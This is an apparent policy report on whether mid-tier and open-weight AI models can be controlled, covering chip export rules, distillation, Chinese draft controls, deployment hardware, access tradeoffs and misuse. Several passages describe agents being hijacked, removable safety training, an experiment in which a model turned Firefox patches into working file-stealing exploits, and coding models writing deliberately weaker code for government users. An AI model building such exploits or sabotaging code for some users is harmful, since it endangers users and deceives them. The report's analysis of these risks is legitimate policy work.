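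Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser suggests that this work helps, but only temporarily. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of scanning with a newer Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on Mozilla's measures of discovery. After defenders clean up a browser with one generation of models, the next generation may still find flaws in it, so defenders will need a new head start each time.

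Both companies chose which results to publish, and neither has shown how many attacks the repairs prevented. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the restrictions, because attackers would have had the models, but so would many more defenders.

The head start was also shorter than Anthropic expected. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. In August, Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits. That gave Glasswing's first partners about four months to prepare, and those who joined in June about two. Fable 5 was of limited use to other defenders because its filters blocked much of their work. Most of them could not scan their code with a Mythos model until Anthropic added one to Claude Security on 21 August.

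## Can models below the top be controlled?

Governments and companies can intervene before a mid-tier model is released. People who say such models can't be controlled are usually thinking of ones that thousands of people have already downloaded. Before Z.ai could publish GLM-5.3, which cut short the defenders' head start, it had to get chips, train the model and decide to release it. In the second half of 2026, the US and Chinese governments both moved to intervene at those steps.

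### Chips for open-weight models

Only a few developers make the strongest open-weight models. In the summer of 2026, Chinese laboratories supplied nearly all the up-to-date ones, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. These developers are well funded. DeepSeek reportedly raised more than $7 billion in one funding round and Moonshot about $2 billion, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026).

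Chinese training runs are large, though much smaller than those at the frontier. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the biggest took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, one twenty-fifth as much as Grok 4. Some of the computing happens outside China. In October 2023, the United States barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not expressly mention renting computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became among the world's leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers.

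A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 H100s and also covers companies from Russia, Iran and 19 other places. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. The rule can also cover chips already in place if the operator starts renting them to such a company. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and should treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

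At half their full speed, 750 H100s would take about 20 months to perform 2 × 10^25 operations, so the limit makes it hard to train a flagship Chinese model in one rented data centre. But the same chips could perform 10^24 operations in a month, which is enough to train a smaller model. A company could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres, but it would need distributed training to use them together.

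The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law to cover such sales. The department now says that renting to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023.

Moonshot could be hit hard, because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its computing abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). The person also thought Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027. But the rule does not cut Moonshot off at once. Some operators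 that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the department will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

A slower schedule would lengthen the lag between open and closed models. Kimi K3 was about three months behind when it came out. If Moonshot were the only open developer, and its next flagship took six months, the lag would grow to about nine months before that model arrived, or about 15 months if the flagship took a year.

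Some other open developers are less exposed than Moonshot. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Z.ai's flagship, GLM-5.5, is late, and the new rule could push it into 2027. But on 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which Z.ai says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If so, the rule may delay the largest open models more than it slows improvement in open models' capabilities.

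### Distillation

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers also depend on the models they are trying to catch up with. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. A developer that has the stronger model's weights can also train on the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, which contain more information than the text alone. Customers of a hosted model usually get only the text.

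Distillation saves computing mainly in post-training. Developers often teach a model difficult tasks by letting it make many attempts and rewarding those that succeed. A model might need about 1,000 attempts to solve a certain kind of programming problem. If a stronger model solves half of these problems, the developer can get a solution from it with about two requests. The weaker model can then learn from every step of that solution, whereas a reward only marks a whole attempt as a success or a failure.

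A developer that distills another company's model still has to pre-train its own. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 400 billion tokens, while a large pre-training run uses tens of trillions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would affect interim releases first, while limits on rented chips would mainly affect the large runs behind flagship models.

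It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of distillation in July, but Moonshot credited Kimi K3's performance to changes to its architecture, and several AI researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible, GZERO Media reported. China's Commerce Ministry calls distillation a neutral method that American companies also use, according to a statement translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*.

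The best sign that distillation matters is the delay of GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had planned to release in November, the month the chip rule took effect. One of Reuters' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay. OpenAI says it has disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps that customers don't normally see. But when Moonshot had trouble getting answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it began to use Google's and Meta's, according to a Russian summary of the Reuters story, *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026).

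If that is right, one company's safeguards achieve little while another company's model is nearly as good and easier to copy. The leading laboratories want to work together on the problem and have asked Congress for antitrust protection to do so, according to the Manhattan Institute. But even perfect cooperation would protect only closed models. Anyone with enough hardware can distil from the open-weight Kimi K3 in private, and no provider can stop them by closing an account. Each new open-weight model therefore makes it permanently cheaper to build smaller models of similar quality.

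### Beijing's draft export controls

China's government has the most direct control over whether Chinese companies publish their weights. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. According to CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Scharre's report, the options went as far as barring public release. Nine days after the Reuters story, President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, reconcile the talks with Xi's speech by suggesting that Beijing is moving towards a tiered system. Companies would release basic models freely, submit more advanced ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive inside China.

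On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls that could put part of this into practice. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model is known to meet the first test and only four meet the second, including Kimi K3. The third could cover many more, because the ranking may be based on overall performance, safety, efficiency or even usage. A cheap and popular model could qualify without being close to the frontier.

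The draft would completely ban companies from exporting AI systems that are very good at writing and running malicious code, evading defences or copying themselves, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Like the top-ten test, this ban has no minimum size.

Whether the rules would reduce open releases depends on how officials use them. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that technology that is already public would be exempt, and that exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. Colville thinks the main question is whether the rules will amount to more than extra paperwork. In the meantime, companies must register before they export any listed technology. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a state-affiliated media account said on 22 October that DeepSeek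 and MiniMax had already completed this process for open release and overseas licensing.

The draft wouldn't restrict foreigners who use Chinese models through a website or an API. In June, by contrast, the US government had cut foreigners off from two hosted models.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a CNAS commentary, calls the draft a possible shift away from Beijing's longstanding support for open-weight models. The draft was still a proposal as of 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the draft becomes final, and could later design models with slightly fewer than two trillion parameters.

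### The hardware needed to run a downloaded model

Once a company publishes a model's weights, many people may have the file but no computer that can run it. The main obstacle is memory. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation. The computer still has to store all 744 billion, because the model may use different ones for the next token.

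The table shows how much memory four open-weight models would need at four bits per parameter, a common level of compression. The last column counts only the chips needed to hold the weights. Long conversations and multiple users require more.

| Model | Parameters | Size at four bits | H100s to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | 1, or one gaming GPU |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 5 |
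| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

At the price Megaspeed paid for its GPUs, the 64 chips recommended for Kimi K3 would cost about $2.2 million to buy. Renting them would be far cheaper, at around $130 an hour, based on a rate of about $2 per chip per hour derived from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Most people will therefore use Kimi K3 on rented machines, and how much the owner can see depends on the service it sells. Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks host open-weight models and charge customers to use them. These companies handle every prompt, so they can add filters and ban users much as Anthropic does. Other companies rent out bare servers, on which customers install whatever they like. These companies know who is paying, but usually not what the customer asks the model to do.

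A check at this stage works only if most hosts carry it out. The Manhattan Institute observes that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and that competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A host that demanded identity documents and blocked suspicious requests would have higher costs than one that didn't, and might lose customers to it. Closed models don't have this problem, because their developers decide who may offer them.

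The November rule could be a starting point, since it already requires data centres to find out who owns their large customers. But its checks cover Chinese ownership, not misuse, and its limit of about 750 H100s is more than 11 times the size of the 64-chip setup. A rule to catch private users of Kimi K3 would have to cover rentals of 18 chips, and one for GLM-5.2 would have to cover rentals of five. Many universities and small businesses make rentals of that size.

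A group that wants to avoid hosts can run GLM-5.2 on a single server with eight chips, which together would cost roughly $270,000. That is expensive for an individual but not for a successful criminal gang. Running EXAONE or another small model takes only a gaming computer, so no host, seller or landlord would have reason to ask questions.

### After the download

Withdrawing a model after release achieves very little. According to Transpacifica, companies might take down published models if Beijing told them to, but this would have no practical effect because copies would remain online.

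Some limits remain. A downloaded copy doesn't improve unless someone retrains it, so defenders who know its capabilities can prepare for it. The authorities can still prosecute people who use it for crimes. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

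The other possibility is to put the safeguards into the weights, so that every copy includes them. Ordinary safety training does not do this well, because the owner of a copy can often undo it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Kimi K3's safeguards did not even stop it from attempting attacks when the British and American institutes tested it.

Researchers have tried two main ways to make safeguards last. The first is to train the model so that later attempts to restore a dangerous ability fail or damage the model. Early versions looked promising in their developers' tests but often failed when other researchers changed the details of the attack. The second, which has held up better, is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In experiments on fairly small models, filtering out text about dangerous biology made the knowledge much harder to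 add back and did little harm to other abilities. But a filtered model could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt, so the method offers less protection against people who can find the right documents.

Filtering is also likely to suit biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but the knowledge needed to find software flaws overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Moonshot's decision to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a commercial attempt at something similar, and its value depends on how much work it takes to reverse. Only one person needs to do that work, because they can then publish the altered copy. Still, safeguards that take a skilled team months to remove would be a real obstacle for most people, and *Beyond the Binary* recommends investing in them as part of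 a tiered release system.

### A ban on Chinese models

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 came out, US officials considered keeping American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to GZERO Media, the White House was looking at adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. More than 20 technology companies objected in the letter of 24 July, and nearly 200 start-ups asked the government not to cut off their access, according to a Chinese statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

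The Entity List is poorly suited to this purpose, because it restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, but Hugging Face could still use Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and The Straits Times reports that Z.ai offers its products through Amazon's cloud. Sanctions could forbid Americans to deal with a company at all, but the main sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and a court might decide that these include published weights.

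American law has so far treated published models as outside its reach. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the 2025 export control on weights, which the Trump administration later rescinded, exempted any model its developer had made public. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is taking advantage of this gap by supporting open weights.

A ban with a proper legal basis could still be partly enforced. Large companies have lawyers and auditors, and the government could fine the big cloud hosts if they kept offering Kimi K3. That would remove Chinese models from much of American business. Models that other developers have built from Chinese ones would be harder to control. Rakuten AI 3.0, for example, was Japan's largest model when it launched in March, and people learned from its configuration files that it was built on DeepSeek-V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are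 Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could edit those files. And no ban would stop an individual from downloading the weights from a foreign site.

The case for a ban depends on its purpose. Rogin and Frankel describe a fear, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, that Beijing could gain influence over technical standards and over software in governments, hospitals and banks. A ban would address that fear because those organisations mostly obey the law. It would do very little against hackers, most of whom would ignore it. Anthropic worries more about authoritarian governments using AI for war and repression, and considers American businesses' use of the models irrelevant to that danger.

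The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, could also block controls on these models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code counts as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code, although researchers do publish and study them.

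A Chinese company abroad has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive foreign material. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In 2025 it upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American users, largely because TikTok could collect data on them. That reasoning would apply to a chatbot on Chinese servers, but much less to a downloaded model that sends nothing to China.

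Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not model weights count as speech. American courts have usually required speech licensing to have clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. The June directive against Anthropic included no published standards.

### Which mid-tier models are controllable

Very large open-weight models such as Kimi K3 can be controlled to a useful degree. The US government can make them slower and more expensive to train, the Chinese government can forbid companies to publish them, and companies that host them can monitor much of their use. The Chinese government's control is the strongest of these, but it may use that control to protect China's own technology or networks, and foreign governments can't rely on it to protect theirs.

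Models that fit on one server have to be controlled almost entirely before release. The same governments can influence the companies that make them, but the chip rule affects these models less, and determined users can avoid hosts. Models that fit on a gaming computer are almost impossible to control at any stage. Many developers can afford to train them, often by distilling from larger public models, and only measures the developer has built into the weights are likely to survive release.

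The groups also change over time. If Z.ai is right that GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size, then abilities that needed a rack of rented chips in July needed only a single server by November.

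## What is lost when access is restricted?

Restricting access to a model can do more harm than good even when the restriction works, because most people who use AI have no bad intent. Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also gets in the way of good ones, which Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call the misuse-use tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They suggest a way to compare the two effects.

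### Weighing misuse against use

Their calculation multiplies two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of that harm a restriction prevents, divided by the share of the legitimate value it destroys. If the product is greater than one, the restriction does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of enforcing it.

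Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that it does 500 times as much damage as an ordinary request does good. The value ratio is then about 0.5. A filter that stops 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the ordinary ones has a targetedness ratio of 18, so the product is 9 and the filter is well worth having. Switching the model off for everyone has a targetedness ratio of 1, so the product is 0.5 and the shutdown destroys twice as much value as the harm it prevents.

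Suppose a government bans a downloadable model, and businesses obey while most criminals keep their copies. The ban might end 80% of the legitimate use but only 5% of the misuse. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the amount of legitimate use lost for each misuse prevented depends partly on whether the authorities can enforce the ban, since the people who evade a weak rule are disproportionately the ones it was meant to stop.

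Where possible, Anderljung and Hazell favor limiting the damage from a misuse or punishing whoever is responsible over restricting access to the model. An email provider that blocks a fraudulent message, for example, doesn't interfere with anyone else's use of the model that wrote it. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper, they consider restrictions on access most justified when some or all of these conditions hold: the potential harm is especially large, other remedies don't work well enough alone, and the restriction can be aimed fairly precisely at misuse.

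Toxic chemicals come close to meeting all three. In 2021, two researchers changed a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within a few hours, the program, running on a 2015 MacBook, listed over 40,000 molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Society has few good defences against a chemical attack, and the few scientists who need such results for legitimate reasons could apply for approval. Fraudulent emails are much less suited to restriction, because they look like marketing emails, and a filter strict enough to stop them would block a lot of ordinary writing. Even for toxins, a restriction would not stop everyone, because the researchers built their program from public data and software.

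The calculation is least helpful for rare catastrophes. If a model adds a one-in-a-million chance per year of a pandemic that kills ten million people, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. At one in 10,000, it is 1,000 deaths a year. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so two people can agree on the method and still disagree about whether to restrict the model.

### How many people use mid-tier models

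The value of legitimate use is easier to estimate. American companies adopted open-weight models quickly in 2026, although the figures vary widely. At Databricks, a software company that relays requests from thousands of businesses to AI models, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, 2026). On a similar service from the cloud company Vercel, their share rose from 13% in April to 56% in August (TechCentral.ie, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). The consulting firm Capgemini put their share on OpenRouter at 72% in September (Marchandon, *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*).

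Users of services such as Vercel's and OpenRouter shop around more than most. Open-weight models also have a larger share of tokens than of spending, and they accounted for only 14% of spending on Vercel's service and 27% on OpenRouter.

Many of the open models in use are also tiny. Hugging Face had 13 million users by the end of 2025, but the median model they downloaded that year had 406 million parameters (Hugging Face, 2026). Kimi K3 has about 7,000 times as many. People use models of that median size to search and label documents, and hardly anyone proposes to restrict them. A rule that covered only the strongest open models would therefore affect far fewer people than one would expect from the download figures.

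Start-ups depend on the stronger open models more than most. On 22 July 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote to the Trump administration to oppose a ban on Chinese models. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half of whom used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. The signatories called a ban a "tax on intelligence" that foreign competitors would not have to pay. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reported one founder, Suhail Doshi, as predicting that hundreds of companies would die instantly. That is probably an exaggeration, since many could switch to closed models at a higher price, but a ban would leave them with few open ones. In September, the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 400 American business decision-makers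 and found that 89% of spending on open models went to Chinese ones, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

### Price, privacy and control

Menlo also found that open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.70 for closed ones. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI work on open models, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. At Menlo's average prices, that volume would cost about $11.5 million a year using only closed models and $2.1 million using only open ones. AT&T's actual bill depends on which models it uses, but the company says cost is critical at this volume and wants to move 70% of the work to open models within a year.

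People who use only closed models benefit too, because competition from open ones pushes prices down. Running a model about as good as GPT-4 cost around $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla attributes much of this drop to open models, especially Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models, which forced other companies to respond in 2024.

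Some organisations choose open-weight models mainly for control rather than price. The data-centre company Digital Realty built its internal chat tool on open-weight models and keeps customer data out of closed models run by other companies. CoreWeave's *Humatica Study Finds Two in Three Enterprises Now Depend on AI* reports on interviews with business leaders and investors by the consultancy Humatica. Of those interviewed, 73% said that protecting what makes their company distinctive would lead them to move an important AI task onto infrastructure they control, while 36% mentioned cost. CoreWeave sponsored the study and sells such infrastructure, so it had an interest in this result.

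Researchers and public bodies can also adapt an open model in ways that its developer never planned. In Lausanne, researchers worked with the Red Cross on an open medical model tuned to the organisation's humanitarian guidelines, and they are preparing clinical trials in Switzerland and Tanzania, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Anderljung and Hazell warn that when academics can't access advanced models, fewer independent people can study what the models do wrong.

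Some of these benefits are smaller than they look. According to Tech.eu, only 51% of developers who use open models get them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. The popular Chinese models also have security problems. The Manhattan Institute cites 2025 tests by CAISI in which attackers hijacked agents built on DeepSeek's models 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on leading American ones. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in CAISI's tests, so openness itself doesn't cause these problems. Still, a company that moved from a Chinese model to a safer one would get better security for the extra money.

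### The argument between Anthropic and the rest of the industry

Two days after the start-ups' letter, larger companies published the letter that Microsoft hosts. Its 25 original signatories did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The New Stack's *25 firms defend open weights*. OpenAI signed later. A White House official had by then dismissed reports of a ban as speculation, but the companies wanted to discourage any broad restrictions.

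Much of the signatories' case concerns market concentration. They argue that if many organisations can build on advanced models, competition will spread from model developers to cloud services, chips and applications, and customers will keep the value of what they build. They also argue that relying on a few closed models is less safe, because each is a single point of failure that can break in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas a large community can examine open models and fix their weaknesses.

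Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. Some people had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business, and Doshi had said a ban would be great for Anthropic. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He agreed with the signatories that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some areas. Both sides also want narrow legal measures against companies that improperly extract a closed model's abilities.

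He proposed that the United States stop selling powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation. He also proposed mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, covering hacking, biological risks and signs that it might act against its developers' intentions. The measures on chips and distillation mainly address his greatest fear, that authoritarian governments will take the lead in AI, while the tests address misuse by everyone else.

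These measures also hurt ordinary users. If chip controls double the time between Moonshot's major releases, as Moonshot reportedly expects, start-ups that rely on Kimi will wait longer for each improvement. The tests would affect fewer people, because Amodei would exempt less capable models, but the tests would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they endanger China too.

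The main disagreement is about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while defence takes years.

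The two sides are partly talking about different things, because the signatories' example is computer security. The best evidence for their view is the break-in at Hugging Face, where hosted models blocked the investigation and the staff turned to GLM-5.2. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. They did in hours what would usually take days, and the passwords and keys in the log stayed on those servers.

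Restricting open-weight models would not have prevented this attack, because the agents were OpenAI's own, but it would have slowed the defence. Hugging Face did not blame safeguards in general, and advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. Vetted access to hosted models would now solve part of the problem, but only for a company that had applied before the attack. That company would still have to send its secrets to somebody else.

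One incident can't settle the question even for hacking, because attackers can benefit from using GLM-5.2 in private for the same reasons defenders can. Amodei has the stronger argument on biology, because a hospital with the same model as a terrorist can't protect its patients the way a software patch protects computers.

### Scarce access at the top

The losses from restricting frontier models are harder to estimate, because they depend on what people would have done with a better model. In his May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Leicht argued that these losses will be very large. He expected access to the best AI to become scarce for three reasons that reinforce one another.

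Security is one reason to restrict access. Developers will first give a dangerous new model to trusted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and the risk of distillation gives them another reason to be selective. Computing power is also scarce. Selling one more copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but every new user of an AI model takes up chips that could serve someone else. Efficiency gains will make today's best model cheap next year, but they won't do the same for next year's best model. Finally, Leicht expects that once the US government has a role in deciding who gets a model, it will use that power as leverage in trade talks and other disputes.

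He imagined a queue, with American security agencies at the front, followed by selected American companies and then customers who pass strict checks. Everyone else would get the model after a few months, perhaps only through a limited product such as a chatbot. By the time they could use it freely, the next model would be moving through the same queue. Companies at the back would compete with better-equipped rivals, and countries would divide into haves and have-nots, with large differences in wealth, public services and security.

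Events since May have supported part of this forecast. The June directive showed that the US government would cut off even its allies with almost no notice. But the queue has been shorter and more selective than Leicht feared. Anyone can now use Fable 5.2, and the main restrictions apply to hacking and biology.

Most people also don't seem to need the best model for most of their work. On Vercel's service, Fable 5's share of spending fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August. Nine out of ten teams that had been using it cut back, and the most common replacement was Opus 5, which cost about half as much. But some customers do want the newest model. Two days after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra arrived on the service, it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models, although it cost twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

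Leicht argues that a company competing with a rival, or a defender facing an attacker, needs the best AI and not just an older model, so a short delay matters if it recurs with every model. On Mozilla's figures, someone who always gets new models four months late is limited to models that can handle tasks about 60% as long as the best can. This could matter a great deal to a power company whose attackers have the newer model, though it hardly matters to a law firm summarising contracts.

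### Dependence on a few companies and one government

Restricting access to the most capable models also gives more power to whoever decides on the exceptions. The frontier already belongs to very few organisations. Menlo reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of American companies' spending on AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of the year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. When these companies vet their customers, they decide which security firms can do advanced work, and they may one day compete with some of those firms.

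Countries that rely on foreign AI can also lose access because of another government's decision. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and almost no other country can afford to keep up. In June, governments and businesses in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski advise such countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own hardware and keep open-weight models as a backup. Leicht suggests they offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual right to the best models. If the US government then tried to cut off access, the companies would risk losing their investment and would lobby against the cutoff.

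Controls at the two levels therefore affect each other. A country that has lost access to a frontier model can fall back on a mid-tier one only if that hasn't been restricted too. Unpredictable controls on frontier models also push customers towards models that are harder to control. In August, a group of US senators complained to the administration that its improvised approach gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

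### Who bears the cost

When a laboratory holds back a new model, its customers keep the old one, so they lose only the difference between two generations, usually for a few weeks or months. This can affect many businesses. In September, 43.8% of businesses were paying Anthropic and 40.6% were paying OpenAI, according to figures from the financial technology company Ramp in Big Technology. Those who lose most are security teams and biologists, whose work looks most like misuse, and foreign organisations that the laboratory or the US government doesn't know well enough to trust.

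Withdrawing a model does much more harm once people are using it. In Humatica's study, two-thirds of companies had a process, product or business model that would get worse or stop working without AI. The June directive lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available, which limited the damage.

An effective ban on Chinese open-weight models would spread the losses more widely, and they would last until the government repealed the ban or other developers filled the gap. Users who could switch to closed models would pay about five times as much per token, based on Menlo's averages. Those who need to keep their data in-house would have to use a weaker model, such as Amazon's Ergo, and would fall almost three months further behind the frontier. Large companies could cope with either outcome, but start-ups would find it harder, and some of those that closed would not reopen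 when the ban ended.

Much less is lost when a rule covers only the users it is meant to protect. In a letter of 29 July, Senator Cotton's office proposed extending the Defense Department's ban on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government. That would reduce the risk of insecure code in federal systems, while a start-up with no government contracts could still use Chinese models such as Kimi.

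## Are dangerous uses confined to the most capable models?

Even a rule that works perfectly on frontier models, and barely burdens ordinary users, does not prevent a harm that someone can do with a weaker model. The value of controlling only the most capable models therefore depends on which harms require them.

### What each harm depends on

Some harms come mainly from the most advanced models. A country that wants a military advantage over a rival needs better AI than the rival has, so a model that both can download won't give it that advantage. The danger of developers losing control of an AI system is also greatest with the newest models, which are the most capable and which people have had the least time to study.

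Helping someone make a known pathogen is one of Toner's fixed-capability targets, because a model that can guide them through the work can still do so after more capable models are released.

Fraud and routine hacking depend mostly on volume. Attackers can make up for a low success rate by trying more often, so the price of each attempt matters as well as the model's ability. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, a run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A criminal with $10,000 could pay for about 8,400 attempts with V4-Pro or 118 with Opus. If V4-Pro succeeded a tenth as often, it would still break into about seven times as many networks. Extra attempts wouldn't help against a network so well defended that V4-Pro failed every time, but most criminals can choose easier targets.

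Many uses of AI don't fit into just one of these groups. Anthropic tested models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks and concluded that even models well short of the frontier will have military uses. The open-weight models it tested typically scored between its mid-sized Sonnet models and its Mythos-class ones. A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens doesn't need a better model than other governments have. Hacking can belong to any of the groups, since a spy agency attacking a hardened target may need the best model, while a cheap one can be enough for a ransomware gang.

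### Turning security fixes into attacks

The clearest evidence that a model below the frontier can do serious damage comes from an experiment Epoch AI published in October 2026. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the "patch gap", the time between developers publishing the fix for a security flaw and users receiving it. Firefox's code is public, so during that time anyone can read the fix and try to work out what the flaw was.

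The team gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. A real attacker could have used the same access to steal saved passwords. Firefox has about 200 million users.

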